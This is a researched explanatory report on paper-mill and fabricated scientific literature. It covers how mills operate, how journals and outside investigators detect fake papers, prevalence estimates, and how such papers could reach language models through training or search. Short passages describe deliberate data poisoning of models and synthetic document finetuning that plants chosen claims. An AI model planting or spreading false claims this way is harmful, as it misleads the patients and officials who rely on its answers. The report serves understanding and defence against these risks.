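# Fabricated and paper-mill literature as a source of error in AI models

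## What fabricated literature is, and why it might mislead AI models

Fabricated scientific literature consists of papers with invented data, experiments, sources or authors. Much of it comes from paper mills, businesses that produce fake or worthless papers or sell places on author lists. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have become another source. People use them to write whole papers, and the models sometimes cite works that do not exist.

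Developers also train these models on huge collections of text that include scientific papers, and many models look papers up while answering a question. A paper that no journal should have published can therefore affect what a chatbot tells a patient or a civil servant. It is hard to establish how often this happens, because the answer depends on several separate facts, and researchers have studied some of them much better than others.

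### What a paper mill sells

In the 1970s, a "paper mill" was a firm that sold essays and theses to students, according to *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations* (Byrne, Park and colleagues, 2022). Those firms are now called essay mills, and "paper mill" refers to businesses that serve researchers. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2020), which advises journal editors, describes paper mills as profit-seeking and possibly illegal organisations that write fraudulent manuscripts. They may also handle submission to a journal and sell authorship after the journal accepts the paper.

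Mills earn the most by working fast. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) write in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* that mills probably use templates, in which whole sentences stay the same from one manuscript to the next while the technical terms change. The mill adds invented experiments and doctored or reused figures. The manuscript must then pass peer review, in which other researchers read it before a journal accepts it. Live Science's *Fake studies are slowing lifesaving medical research* explains that reviewers are volunteers who usually assume the research is real. Some mills avoid them by inventing reviewers.

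Most buyers need a publication more than a result. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist who searches papers for faked images, told a COPE forum that doctors at Chinese hospitals must publish a paper to finish medical school or win promotion, but get no time off for research and often have no laboratory. The price of authorship looks small compared with the higher salary that promotion brings. In *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill*, Abalkina (2021) traced the clients of one Russian mill to at least 39 countries and found that some grant holders bought co-authorship to show their funders some output.

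The best evidence on prices comes from the mills' own advertising. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collected 18,710 advertisements, with 51,812 dated prices, from seven mills in India, Iraq, Uzbekistan, Latvia, Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan. The median price is $788 for the first place on an article's author list, $676 for the second and $420 for the fifth. All five places on a five-author paper come to about $3,000. Prices for a first place range from $57 at the Indian mill to $5,631 at the Russian one. The Indian mill also sold textbook authorships, patents and a "national" award.

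These are asking prices from a convenience sample. The team chose mills whose advertisements were easy to collect, and Retraction Watch's *Buying a first author slot* notes that the sample includes none from China or Iran, two of the largest markets. An advertisement doesn't prove a sale, but some can be matched to published papers. In March 2024 the Iraqi mill offered places on a paper about solar batteries for $350 to $600 each, and in September the journal *Energy Systems* published a paper with the advertised title. When the Russian firm noticed the researchers, it added 17,763 decoy listings to its website, with titles derived from published articles.

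Citations can also be bought. For *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) invented a scientist, used ChatGPT to write 20 papers in the scientist's name, and posted them on preprint servers, sites that host papers before peer review. The papers cited only one another. Google Scholar, the most widely used academic search engine in the team's survey of university staff, credited the invented scientist with 380 citations. It also indexed papers that existed only as entries in the other papers' reference lists. The team then paid a vendor $300 for 50 more citations, which appeared within 40 days in five published papers, four of them in a special issue of a chemistry journal. Any search tool or training filter that treats citations as a mark of quality can therefore be misled by fabricated or purchased ones.

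### False origin and false content

A paper has a false origin if it misstates who did the work or how the text was produced. It has false content if what it reports about the world is untrue, for example because an experiment never took place or a conclusion is wrong. The trade in papers involves both faults, and much confusion about AI models comes from mistaking one for the other.

A laboratory might carry out a genuine study and sell the fourth place on its author list. The sale makes the byline false but doesn't affect the measurements, so the only false information a model would learn from the paper is one author's name.

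An honest study can have sound provenance (the record of where it came from and who vouches for it) and still report a result that fails to replicate, meaning that other researchers repeat the study and do not get the same result. Full Fact's *Paper Mills* describes a likely example, a much-publicised study of whether the temperature of drinks affects the health of Asian and white Americans differently. The researchers made so many comparisons that their few positive results probably arose by chance. A researcher who runs 20 independent tests for effects that do not exist, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, has a 64% chance of getting at least one. A model can learn errors from such papers, so even a literature with no fakes would mislead models to some degree, and the damage from fabrication is the error it adds.

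Suppose a researcher does real experiments, has a model write them up without disclosing it, and checks every sentence. The paper's origin is false, at least to readers who assume the researcher wrote the prose, but its content is sound, so deleting it from a model's training data would remove true information. The danger comes from unchecked sentences, especially invented references, which cite works that do not exist. An audit in *The Lancet* found them in one of every 277 biomedical papers from early 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). An invented reference doesn't change the paper's own measurements, but it is still false content because the paper uses it to claim that somebody else found something.

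Invented data usually have both faults. The Conversation's *Fake papers are contaminating the world's scientific literature* describes a 2018 cancer paper which suggested that a little-known molecule, SNHG1, might interact with the chemical reactions that a researcher at Wayne State University was studying. He and his colleague Steven Zielske ran a series of experiments and found no link. Zielske then noticed that two of the paper's graphs, supposedly for different cell lines, were identical. The journal eventually retracted, or publicly withdrew, the paper, citing "falsified materials and/or data". A paper with invented data can still reach a true conclusion, because a mill that imitates well-established results will sometimes report a correct one. A model would then learn a correct claim along with a description of an experiment that never happened.

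Only false content can teach a model something false about the world, but a false origin is a warning sign. Somebody who bought a place on the author list cannot vouch for the data, and a business that produces manuscripts in bulk saves money by skipping the experiments. Bik told the COPE forum that mill papers usually contain fabricated data. False origin also tends to leave traces in the text, such as tortured phrases, which are garbled synonyms for standard technical terms left by software that rewords copied text. An example is "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac built a tool that searches 130 million papers every week for such clues, according to Popular Science's *Fake papers are contaminating the world's scientific literature*. But treating the number of papers with suspicious origins as the number of false claims would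 overstate how many falsehoods models could learn from them.

### How a model takes in a paper

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. The model receives passages from a corpus, the collection of text used to train it, and predicts how each one continues. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the right continuation slightly more likely next time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these weights as the strengths of the connections inside the model's network. A single paper usually changes the weights only a little, but a claim that recurs across hundreds of documents shifts them in the same direction hundreds of times.

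Post-training then shapes the pretrained model into an assistant, typically through sample answers and ratings of the model's replies. The facts mostly come from pretraining. Post-training has more influence on how the model responds, including how readily it expresses doubt about a source.

Fabricated papers can also reach a model through retrieval, in which the model looks up documents or data while it answers and the text it finds is added to its input alongside the user's question. The model's weights do not change, so the effect ends with the conversation. But a single fake paper can be enough to mislead the model if it ranks first in the search results, and chatbots have described the invented disease bixonimania as real in this way.

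A retraction does not automatically reach a model by either route. The information scientist Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT to evaluate each of 217 articles 30 times. Journals had retracted or attached warnings to these articles, or critics had flagged them online. None of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned these problems, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, and ChatGPT rated some of the retracted papers as high quality. Thelwall limited his conclusion to the version he tested, and later models may do better.

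### Contamination, by accident or design

Researchers use the word "contamination" for several largely unrelated problems. The one closest to paper mills is accidental contamination, in which false material gets into a training corpus although nobody aimed it at a model. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced a clear case. Software used to digitise two articles from the 1950s joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next, creating "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that does not exist. Decades later the phrase turned up in Iranian papers, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. When the team gave snippets of the original articles to several models, OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently continued them with the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not.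 From what they knew of each model's training data, the team concluded that the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages.

The team found the error again in the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which is good evidence that a stray error can pass from print into a model and stay there. It is weaker evidence that models believe the error. A model that completes a garbled sentence correctly has memorized it, but it might not tell a student that such a microscope exists.

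In data poisoning, somebody deliberately plants false material so that a model will learn or retrieve it. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) points to troll farms, which already produce untruthful web content in bulk, as one possible source. A paper mill also deceives on purpose, but it deceives journals and promotion committees, and any effect on a model is a by-product. A poisoner can write many documents that all make the same false claim, whereas a mill's customers rarely care what their papers claim, so its output is spread across whatever topics sell. Experiments on poisoning therefore probably overstate the effect of mill papers on models. The exception would be a narrow field where mills cluster, such as the role of small RNA molecules in cancer, which Bik named in 2020.

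Some uses of "contamination" involve no false literature. *When Words Change the Model* (2025) uses "data contamination" for test questions that leak into training data, so that a model's score overstates its ability. The questions and answers may all be correct. Models that train on their own output can also get worse over successive rounds, even if no document contains a false claim. *SynthSentry* (2026), which covers detecting machine-made text in training data, draws on research into this decline in image generators and code-writing models.

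### The argument in five premises

The case for worry about AI safety (the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm) and AI governance (the rules and institutions that control them) runs as follows:

1. Fabricated work is common enough to matter.
2. It reaches models, through training or through retrieval.
3. Filters do not remove it.
4. Models come to believe what it claims.
5. All of this holds for writing on AI safety and governance in particular.

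If all five premises are true, fabricated literature causes models to make errors about AI safety and governance. If any premise is false, the conclusion fails, though a premise can hold for only one of the two routes, training or search. For example, a developer might clean its training corpus thoroughly and still connect the finished model to a search engine that doesn't filter out fabricated papers.

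The first premise needs an estimate of prevalence, the share of a body of literature that is fabricated. Scancar and colleagues cite more than 400,000 suspected mill papers in 20 years, but every such estimate depends on the detector used. A detector has a sensitivity, the share of fabricated papers it flags, and a specificity, the share of sound papers it does not flag, and a modest error in either can make the estimate badly wrong. How much fabrication is "enough to matter" depends on how many false documents it takes to change a model's answers, which is part of the fourth premise.

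That premise is also the one that most needs precise language. As a working definition, a model believes a claim if it asserts the claim and reasons from it across many differently worded questions, and maintains it when challenged. Repeating a phrase is not nearly enough. Researchers can test for belief in this sense with synthetic document finetuning, in which they train a model further on machine-written documents that all assume a chosen claim is true. They then measure belief depth, which is how closely the planted claim behaves like knowledge the model learned normally. These experiments establish what false documents can do under favourable conditions, but not what existing fake papers have done.

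As for the last premise, most of what is known about paper mills comes from biomedicine, where formulaic experiments are easy to fake and hospital doctors have a strong reason to buy papers. Participants at the COPE forum had also seen mill papers in computer science, engineering and the social sciences. But a paper on AI policy often has no data to invent, so its weak point is more likely to be its sources. Some questions in the field are also so new that they may be data voids, where so little sound material exists that a few false documents dominate. On such a question, three or four fabricated papers could be enough to mislead a model, even if such papers are rare overall.

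## How fabricated papers are detected

Proving that an experiment never took place usually requires inspecting the raw data or repeating the work, and few journals have time for either. Investigators therefore look for traces of how paper mills operate, such as odd wording or reused images. Most of these traces are evidence that a paper came from a mill, from which investigators infer that its content is probably false.

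### Nonsense papers and tortured phrases

In 2005 scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released SCIgen, a joke program that writes computer science papers. It uses a grammar, a fixed set of sentence patterns, which it fills in with random technical terms, and it adds graphs and citations. One paper, which a conference accepted, opens by suggesting that, without congestion control, "the evaluation of web browsers might never have occurred". Other people later used the program to pad their publication records.

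SCIgen has a limited set of patterns, so its wording recurs, and the computer scientist Cyril Labbé wrote software that recognises it. In 2014 two large publishers, Springer Nature and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), retracted more than 100 computer-generated papers, and a year later Springer Nature released Labbé's software free of charge, according to Retraction Watch's *publisher retracting five papers because of clear evidence* (2021). IOP Publishing, which belongs to Britain's Institute of Physics, was still retracting computer-generated papers in 2021. That year Cabanac and Labbé counted 243 SCIgen papers in the literature. Publishers had dealt with only a small fraction of them, so they had evidently not run the detector on everything already in print.

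Tortured phrases are garbled technical terms that appear when a paper mill disguises copied text. Journals use plagiarism software to compare each submission with earlier work, so the mill rewords the text with a program called a "text spinner". The spinner treats technical terms like any other words, turning "immune system" into "invulnerable framework" and "natural language processing" into "herbal language processing". Besançon (2025), in *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"*, points out that people writing in a second language may write clumsy sentences but generally know the standard terms of their own field. Tortured phrases are therefore much better evidence of fabrication than clumsy English is.

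Cabanac's Problematic Paper Screener scans the literature for papers that contain several of these phrases, using a list of known ones that its makers maintain. A person then reads the flagged passages. Many checkers post their findings on PubPeer, a website where researchers criticise published papers. IRIT, the computer science institute in Toulouse that hosts the Screener, asks users to report false positives. A study presented at the Peer Review Congress counted a paper as "tortured" if it had at least five of the phrases, or if it had fewer and a human judged it problematic. By that rule, 344 publishers published 20,066 tortured papers between 2005 and 2024.

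Human review matters because a tortured phrase can appear in a paper for legitimate reasons. Besançon's essay, for example, quotes so many of these phrases that he expects the Screener to flag it and a reader to clear it. With human review, the tool's specificity is probably high. Its sensitivity is unknown, since it cannot find unlisted phrases or paper-mill articles that were never run through paraphrasing software.

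Searching for tortured phrases still leads to retractions. Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (October 2026) reported that IOP Publishing had withdrawn nearly 100 papers from three series of conference proceedings because they contained such phrases. One paper described "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes", meaning smart grids and smart homes. Such wording is strong evidence of disguised copying but weaker evidence of false results, because the copied passage may describe real work by someone else.

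In October 2023 the publisher Sage retracted a paper and, in the notice, mistakenly attributed its tortured phrases to a language model. Cabanac objected that he could reproduce the phrases with a spinner called Spinbot but not with GPT models, and Sage corrected the notice, according to AcademicJobs' *Retraction Correction Reveals Tortured Phrases in Scientific Writing Predate AI Language Models*. A language model will write this way if someone asks it to replace every word with a synonym, as Besançon did with his own abstract, but a mill has no reason to ask for that when the same model can paraphrase fluently.

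### Classifiers trained on retracted papers

A classifier, a program that learns to sort documents from labelled examples, can pick up subtler habits of style than a list of phrases, which contains only what somebody has already noticed. In *Analyzing the Evolution of Scientific Misconduct*, Bless, Waldis and colleagues (2025) took their examples from Retraction Watch's database, which gives reasons for each retraction. It attributes 3,605 of the papers they used to paper mills. They matched mill papers with an equal number of unretracted papers from the same years and fields, and trained several small language models to tell the two groups apart. The best model had an F1 score of 0.93 on the quarter of the papers they had kept aside for the final test.

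F1 combines two measures. Recall is another name for sensitivity, the share of mill papers that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged papers that really come from mills. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test contains 100 mill papers and 100 others, and the classifier flags 93 of the mill papers and 7 of the others. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.93. In a real journal, where sound papers far outnumber fabricated ones, the same classifier would have much lower precision, and therefore a lower F1.

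The choice of comparison papers probably also makes the classifier look better than it is. Bless and colleagues used highly cited papers because these are less likely to be fraudulent, so the classifier may have learned in part to separate highly cited papers from ordinary ones. A classifier can also easily pick up irrelevant clues, such as the type of file a paper came from. In the team's vocabulary analysis, retracted papers in the physical sciences overused vague adverbs such as "vigorously" and "comprehensively", but also the non-word "erefore", which the team attributes to a PDF conversion error.

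Text classifiers are better at recognising a paper mill's writing style than at finding invented results. For papers retracted over falsified or fabricated data, the best F1 score was only 0.80. The team suggests this is because the fraud is often in the data and does not affect the prose. A researcher who changes numbers in a spreadsheet can still describe them normally. When the team ran the classifiers on hundreds of thousands of abstracts from 1980 to 2024, the yearly share flagged as mill papers had a correlation of 0.79 with confirmed mill retractions. The classifier for falsified data showed no such relationship.

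Detection scores are lower when fraudulent papers are compared with closely matched genuine ones. Markowitz (2026), in *Retractions Revisited*, compared 800 papers retracted for fraud with 800 genuine ones, mostly biomedical, from 2013 to 2025. Two language models classified 16,663 retraction notices to identify the fraud cases, and a third was used where their results differed. Each fraudulent paper was then matched with a genuine one from the same journal and year, and 98% of the pairs also shared a topic. This matching removes many of the clues that come from a journal's subject or style.

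Guessing would be right half the time on these pairs. Five features that earlier research had linked to deliberately obscure writing, such as jargon and abstract wording, gave 60.7% accuracy. The best model, which used counts of words and two-word phrases, reached 75.6%. It flagged 77.4% of the fraudulent papers, but also 26.1% of the genuine ones. Those rates give an F1 score of about 0.76, close to what Bless and colleagues found for falsified data. Markowitz concludes that the method is not accurate enough to identify fraud in individual papers.

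Fraudulent papers contained fewer adjectives, which accounted for 86% of the link between fraud and obscure writing. Markowitz attributes this to people having fewer details to report when they describe something that never happened. If that is right, the signal comes from the lack of a real experiment and might persist even if a mill changes its style, though a language model can easily invent plausible details.

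Adding information about the authors and the journal improves the scores but can bias the model against low-ranked journals. In *Pub-Guard-LLM*, Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025) trained a model for editors to use before peer review. It predicts retraction from a biomedical paper's title and abstract, together with ratings of its authors, their institutions and the journal. Its average F1 score was 0.76 with the ratings and 0.67 without them. When the team compared its predictions for similar papers from more and less prestigious sources, they found signs of bias against low-ranked journals in 46% of 2,192 test cases.

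When the team gave the model related, unretracted papers to read alongside each submission, the number of cases of that bias fell by 82%, but the F1 score also fell, to 0.50. The ratings could help a mill that places its work in a good journal and hurt an unknown researcher with honest data. Bless and colleagues warn of similar unfairness to people who write in a second language or use cheap translation services.

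Pub-Guard-LLM also writes a reason for each verdict. It learned to write these reasons from a larger model that had been given each paper's retraction status and instructed to argue the case firmly, so a fluent reason is not independent evidence of fraud. A correct prediction of retraction is not independent evidence of fraud either, because journals also retract papers for honest mistakes.

### Copied and altered images

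A mill without a laboratory still needs pictures of cells or gels, and reusing old ones is easy. Besançon describes images that appear twice in one paper under different labels, or in unrelated papers as evidence for different things. Some authors rotate or crop the copy to hide the reuse. Programs such as ImageTwin help investigators find duplicates. A duplicate is stronger evidence than awkward prose, because one photograph cannot show the results of two different experiments. It may still be an honest mistake, so someone has to ask the authors for the original images.

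General-purpose AI models that read images might take over some of this work. *THEMIS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well they do it with 4,054 questions. Experts selected real manipulations from retracted papers for 152 of them, and the researchers constructed the rest. For some, they altered figures from published research by pasting part of one image into another, copying an object within the same image, generating or editing images with AI, or duplicating panels with changes such as rotation or scaling. For others, they paired a sound figure with text that contradicted it.

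GPT-5 came first among 16 models, scoring 56% on an index that combines the tasks and penalises uneven performance. On the altered figures, it correctly identified 73% of the copied objects but only 44% of the splices and 44% of the AI-generated images. Copied objects are easier to detect because they can leave both matching regions and unnatural edges, while a splice usually leaves only the edges. GPT-5 was also poor at marking where the forgery was in the image, which an editor would need to know before confronting an author.

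The task was much harder when a duplicated panel had been edited in several ways. GPT-5's F1 score fell from 0.38 with one edit to 0.17 with three. The model had to name the edits as well as recognise the copy, so the scores understate how often it could have given an editor a useful warning. But Ma and colleagues report that models often missed the duplication altogether. Blurring the images, which a mill can do in seconds, also reduced performance sharply.

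All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best current ones may do considerably better. Even a perfect search for duplicates would miss a newly generated image, because no earlier copy exists. Detection then depends on whether the image itself looks artificial, which becomes harder to tell as image generators improve.

### Authors who never work together twice

People who buy authorship of the same paper usually do not know one another, and most will never publish together again. *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises* (Porter and McIntosh, 2024) describes a detector that uses this pattern and ignores the text.

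Their main measure is the clustering coefficient, which describes how closely a researcher's co-authors are connected to one another. If someone has *n* co-authors in a given year, and *m* pairs of those co-authors have also written together, then:

clustering coefficient = 2*m* / *n*(*n* − 1)

A doctoral student who writes 21 papers with the same four colleagues has a clustering coefficient of 1, because all six possible pairs of those colleagues have written together. A student who buys a place on 21 papers, each with four different strangers, has 84 co-authors. They could form 3,486 pairs, but only 126 of those pairs share a paper, so the coefficient is about 0.04.

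Porter and McIntosh calculated this figure for researchers in Dimensions, a large publication database. They selected people who had published their first paper less than ten years earlier, had more than 20 papers in a single year, and had a very rare combination of network size and clustering. Their most frequent co-author also had to be fairly junior, which excluded students who publish a lot because they work with a prolific professor. Finally, they kept only researchers linked to one another through shared papers, since people who buy many authorships should sometimes end up on the same paper by chance. For 2020 to 2022, this left 2,056 people.

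The Problematic Paper Screener relies mainly on text, so it provided an independent check on the network method. Of 3,739 papers that the Screener had flagged, 10% had an author from the suspicious group, compared with 1.2% in random samples of the literature. This difference shows that the network method detects a real signal, but the method cannot replace the Screener, because 90% of the flagged papers had no such author.

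Some of the misses are probably due to how mills sell their work. When Porter and McIntosh also counted people who had written with a suspicious author, they linked 94% of the flagged papers from Pakistan to the network, but only 25% of those from China. They suggest that some mills sell authorships one at a time while others sell whole papers. A whole paper bought by a single hospital department would have a normal-looking author list.

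The method can also implicate innocent people. A statistician may work with many unconnected teams, and a dishonest lead author can sell a place on a genuine study without telling the others. The database sometimes confuses researchers with similar names. Porter and McIntosh therefore treat a match as a reason to investigate the person, never as proof of misconduct.

The author list is the hardest trace for a mill to remove. A convincing list needs someone with an established career, who has a reputation to lose. A mill could pay such a person a great deal, or add their name without permission and risk a complaint. It could also reuse the names of earlier customers, but anyone it used often would acquire the pattern that the method is designed to find. Selling only to groups who already work together would solve the problem, but the mill would lose most of the market for individual author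 places.

### Why the signals decay

A trace is useful only while mills continue to leave it, and publishing a detector gives them a reason to stop. They can run their manuscripts through a free tool before submitting them. Bless and colleagues acknowledge that someone could study their published classifier to evade it, but they think openness is worth the risk.

Porter and McIntosh found that the share of journal articles the Screener flagged for tortured phrases rose for several years and then dropped in 2022. They suggest that publishers had started to screen for the phrases or that mills had reacted. ChatGPT came out at the end of that year, so it cannot have caused much of the drop. The phrases persisted at conferences. IRIT lists 657 papers with tortured phrases from a single IEEE conference in 2024, so some mills evidently keep using old tools where nobody checks.

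Other signals have reversed. In a 2016 study of about 250 pairs of papers, Markowitz and a colleague found that fraudulent papers were harder to read than genuine ones. In the 2026 study they were easier to read, so treating difficult prose as a sign of fraud would now cast more suspicion on genuine papers. Markowitz guesses that the change is due to mills now producing simple, formulaic prose.

Classifiers also go out of date because they learn from retracted papers, and retraction is slow. In the data that Bless and colleagues used, half of all retractions came more than 475 days after publication, and one in five took longer than 3.6 years. The training examples therefore reflect how mills worked some time ago, and include only papers that somebody caught. If investigators found many of them through tortured phrases, a classifier trained on them will be best at finding more papers with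 such phrases.

Language models make detection harder because mills no longer need to copy. A mill can generate a new manuscript in correct English, without tortured phrases. Careless users still leave other traces. Besançon cites published papers that contain "regenerate response", the label of a ChatGPT button, or model output that mentions a "last knowledge update". These traces are as easy to search for as tortured phrases and even easier to delete.

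Software that detects AI writing cannot reliably tell fabricated papers from honest ones, because even a perfect detector would show only whether a model wrote the text. It would flag honest work that a model had polished and miss an invented experiment that a person had written up. Besançon notes that subtle use of a language model is hard to recognise in a single paper. Researchers can estimate how common such use is across a journal by counting words that became popular after ChatGPT appeared, but the estimate cannot identify which papers are fabricated.

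More durable methods compare a manuscript with facts outside it. One is to check that the works it cites exist, which can expose invented references however well the paper is written. Another is to look for its title in a mill's advertisements.

Known signs of fabrication become less useful mainly for detecting new papers. A mill cannot rewrite what it published in 2019, so the old signs still help identify fabricated papers in an archive. Anyone filtering a collection of scientific papers, including a developer preparing a training corpus, is therefore likely to catch a larger share of the older fabrications than of the recent ones.

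### What publishers catch and what outsiders find

Plagiarism software is the oldest check used before peer review, and text spinners are designed to evade it. Some publishers have added other checks. After a scandal in 2022, IOP Publishing announced it would run every submission through software that detects tortured phrases, according to Editage's *IOP Publishing renounces 350 papers due to systematic and citation manipulation*. The public rarely learns how many papers these checks stop, because a rejected manuscript leaves no published record and its authors can send it to another journal.

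Publishers also hold evidence that outsiders cannot see, including the original author list and the reviewers' reports. An author added between submission and acceptance may have bought the place from a paper mill. *Ceramics International* withdrew 56 papers in 2026 over problems that included suspicious authorship changes and overlapping images (Retraction Watch, *Ceramics journal pulls dozens of papers flagged for integrity concerns*, 2026). Sage retracted 43 papers after an internal investigation found signs of outside involvement and manipulated peer review in a special issue (Retraction Watch, *Sage issues dozens of retractions from two journals it acquired*, 2026). In both cases the journals had all this information before publication.

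Editors are not always a safeguard either. Retraction Watch reported in *Computing journal retracts 13 papers, including four from past EIC* (2026) that a journal on computing in biomedicine retracted 13 papers, including four by its former editor-in-chief, in October 2026 for suspicious authorship changes and irrelevant citations.

Many of the largest cases began outside the publisher. IOP retracted 350 papers in 2022 after an anonymous whistleblower and the Problematic Paper Screener prompted an investigation, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts 350 papers at once* (2022). IOP then found peer review reports with identical content, which only the publisher could have noticed earlier. In late October 2026 IEEE retracted 1,417 conference papers after outside researchers matched them to advertisements. *创纪录的撤稿* ("A record retraction") by 王 (2026) quotes Abalkina, who led that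 research, as saying conference papers do not get the same integrity checks as submissions to IEEE's journals.

After outsiders report papers, some publishers retract far more of them than others. IRIT's table shows that IEEE has retracted all 418 flagged papers from one 2024 conference and 583 of the 657 from another. *Materials Today: Proceedings*, an Elsevier title, has retracted 349 of 643. *AIP Conference Proceedings* has retracted 8 of 971, so a program that removes only retracted papers would accept the other 963.

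## How much of the scientific literature comes from paper mills

Published estimates of the share of papers that come from mills range from 0.01% to well above 10%, mainly because researchers count different things. Some count retracted papers, others count manuscripts that publishers stop before publication, and others count published papers whose wording resembles that of known mill products. None of these is a count of false findings, and most estimates use mill origin as a stand-in for fabrication.

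### Retractions

Journals retracted 119 papers in 2002 and more than 4,600 in 2022, according to Retraction Watch's *Nearing 5,000 retractions* (2022). By then there were about 8 retractions for every 10,000 papers published. Nature's *More than 10,000 research papers were retracted in 2023* (2023) reported that 2023 set a new record. Nature calculated the retraction rate differently, as the share of each year's papers that journals later retracted. In a passage that Borgesius quotes, Nature put this share at more than 0.2% for 2022, over three times the share a decade earlier.

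Most of the 2023 retractions came from Hindawi, an open-access publisher that Wiley bought in 2021. Paper mills had infiltrated its special issues, which are collections of papers on one theme, often run by guest editors. Hindawi retracted over 8,000 articles in 2023, more than all publishers combined had retracted in any earlier year, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023). Wiley estimated the lost revenue at $35 million to $40 million for the financial year and decided to drop the Hindawi name. By May 2024, Wiley had retracted more than 11,300 papers in two years and was closing 19 journals, though a spokesperson attributed the closures to other factors, such as low submissions (Inside Higher Ed, 2024).

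A retraction rate mostly measures how much cleaning up publishers have done. A publisher that never investigates its archive will have a low rate however many fakes it has printed. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, compiled 32,786 suspected mill papers from experts' lists and the Problematic Paper Screener. Journals had retracted 28.7% of the 29,956 they found in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. If that share held for all mill papers, there would be about 3.5 for every one retracted. The real ratio is probably higher, because journals are more likely to retract a paper that an investigator has listed than one that nobody suspects.

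### Suspicious submissions

In 2022 the Committee on Publication Ethics and STM, a trade association of scientific publishers, examined 53,000 manuscripts submitted to six publishers. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that the share of suspicious manuscripts ranged from 2% to 46% across journals. Plagiarism Today's *Researcher Claims 2% of Published Papers Resemble Paper Mill Works* reports that most journals could expect about 2%. The very high figures probably come from journals that had already accepted mill papers, since mills tend to return to journals where they have succeeded.

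Later screening has produced figures on both sides of 2%. More than 50 publishers now use STM's Integrity Hub, which combines 20 detection tools. According to STM (2026), it screens 200,000 papers a month and intercepts about 1,000 (0.5%) as suspected mill work. Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* also gave a figure of 1,000, but when the Hub was screening only 125,000 papers a month (0.8%). The share may have fallen because the publishers that joined later receive fewer fakes, or because mills have learned to evade the tools.

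Wiley's tool flags up to one in seven submissions. The research integrity unit at Frontiers, a publisher in Lausanne, rejects about 40,000 manuscripts a year, more than a quarter of submissions, according to the Swiss research magazine Horizons. The unit presumably rejects papers for many reasons besides mill involvement.

Figures for paper-mill submissions are hard to convert into a share of published papers, because editors reject many of the manuscripts and a mill may send the same one to several journals at once, so that more than one publisher counts it. An interception rate, on the other hand, leaves out every fake that passed the screening, and those are the fakes that readers and AI models will encounter.

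### Published papers under suspicion

The lowest estimate includes only papers that investigators have already flagged as suspicious. Horizons compares the roughly 32,000 suspected papers in Richardson and colleagues' collection with the 270 million texts in OpenAlex, which gives 0.01%. This is a minimum, since most fields have few investigators. According to The New York Times (2025), Richardson's team also statistically modeled how quickly suspicious papers come to light, and estimated that the true number may be 100 times larger. That would be about 3.3 million papers, or 1.2% of the catalogue.

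A better-known total is much smaller. At least 400,000 papers published between 2000 and 2022 show signs of mill production, while journals retracted or corrected only 55,000 papers in that period, according to Slashdot's *Paper Mills Have Flooded Science With 400,000 Fake Studies, Experts Warn*. Adam Day, who runs the London detection-software company Clear Skies, estimated that mills produced as many as 2% of all papers published in 2022 and about 3% of those in biology and medicine. At a rate of 2%, about 114,000 of the 5.7 million papers published in 2024 would have come from mills.

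The 400,000 and 3% estimates both come from Day's analysis, which Nature reported in 2023, so they don't corroborate each other. Day used a tool to search for papers whose text resembled that of known mill products. He shared the results with Nature but did not publish them or explain how the tool works, partly to avoid helping mills evade it. According to Plagiarism Today, critics objected that the tool might flag honest papers that follow a common template. Without a published sensitivity and specificity, nobody can correct the estimates for such mistakes.

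### The BMJ study of cancer research

*Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, published in the *BMJ* in January 2026, also relies on similar wording, but it reports how often its detector makes mistakes. Scancar and colleagues began with 2,202 retracted cancer papers that Retraction Watch's database attributes to mills. They added an equal number of comparison papers and trained BERT, a small language model, to tell the two groups apart using only titles and abstracts. The model scores each sentence separately and averages the scores. The team chose a threshold that would keep false accusations rare, even if that meant missing some mill papers.

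The researchers kept 551 of the papers aside for a first test, in which the model flagged 239 of 276 mill papers and 12 of 275 comparison papers. The second test used 3,100 new comparison papers and 3,094 suspected mill papers that experts in image manipulation had listed. The model flagged 2,698 of the suspected papers and 27 of the comparison papers.

The team also tried the model on 873 cancer papers in which earlier studies had found problems with cell lines or genetic sequences. It flagged 72% of them, although it had no information about these problems. Honest laboratories sometimes make such mistakes, so the team did not expect it to flag them all.

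Scancar and colleagues then ran the model on 2,647,471 original cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024. It flagged 261,245, or 9.87%. The yearly share rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. The number of flagged papers peaked in 2022 and then fell slightly. The team suggests this may be because publishers began to stop more mill papers, mills changed their templates after AI writing tools appeared, or the database had not yet listed all the recent papers. In the top tenth of journals by impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal, the share passed 10% in 2022, so keeping only papers from prestigious journals would not solve the problem.

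A flag means that a paper's title and abstract resemble those of retracted mill papers. The paper may come from a mill or involve some other misconduct. It may also be an honest study that a mill copied, or one whose authors picked up the style of mill papers in their field. The model may also be wrong. The team warns against treating a flag as an accusation.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

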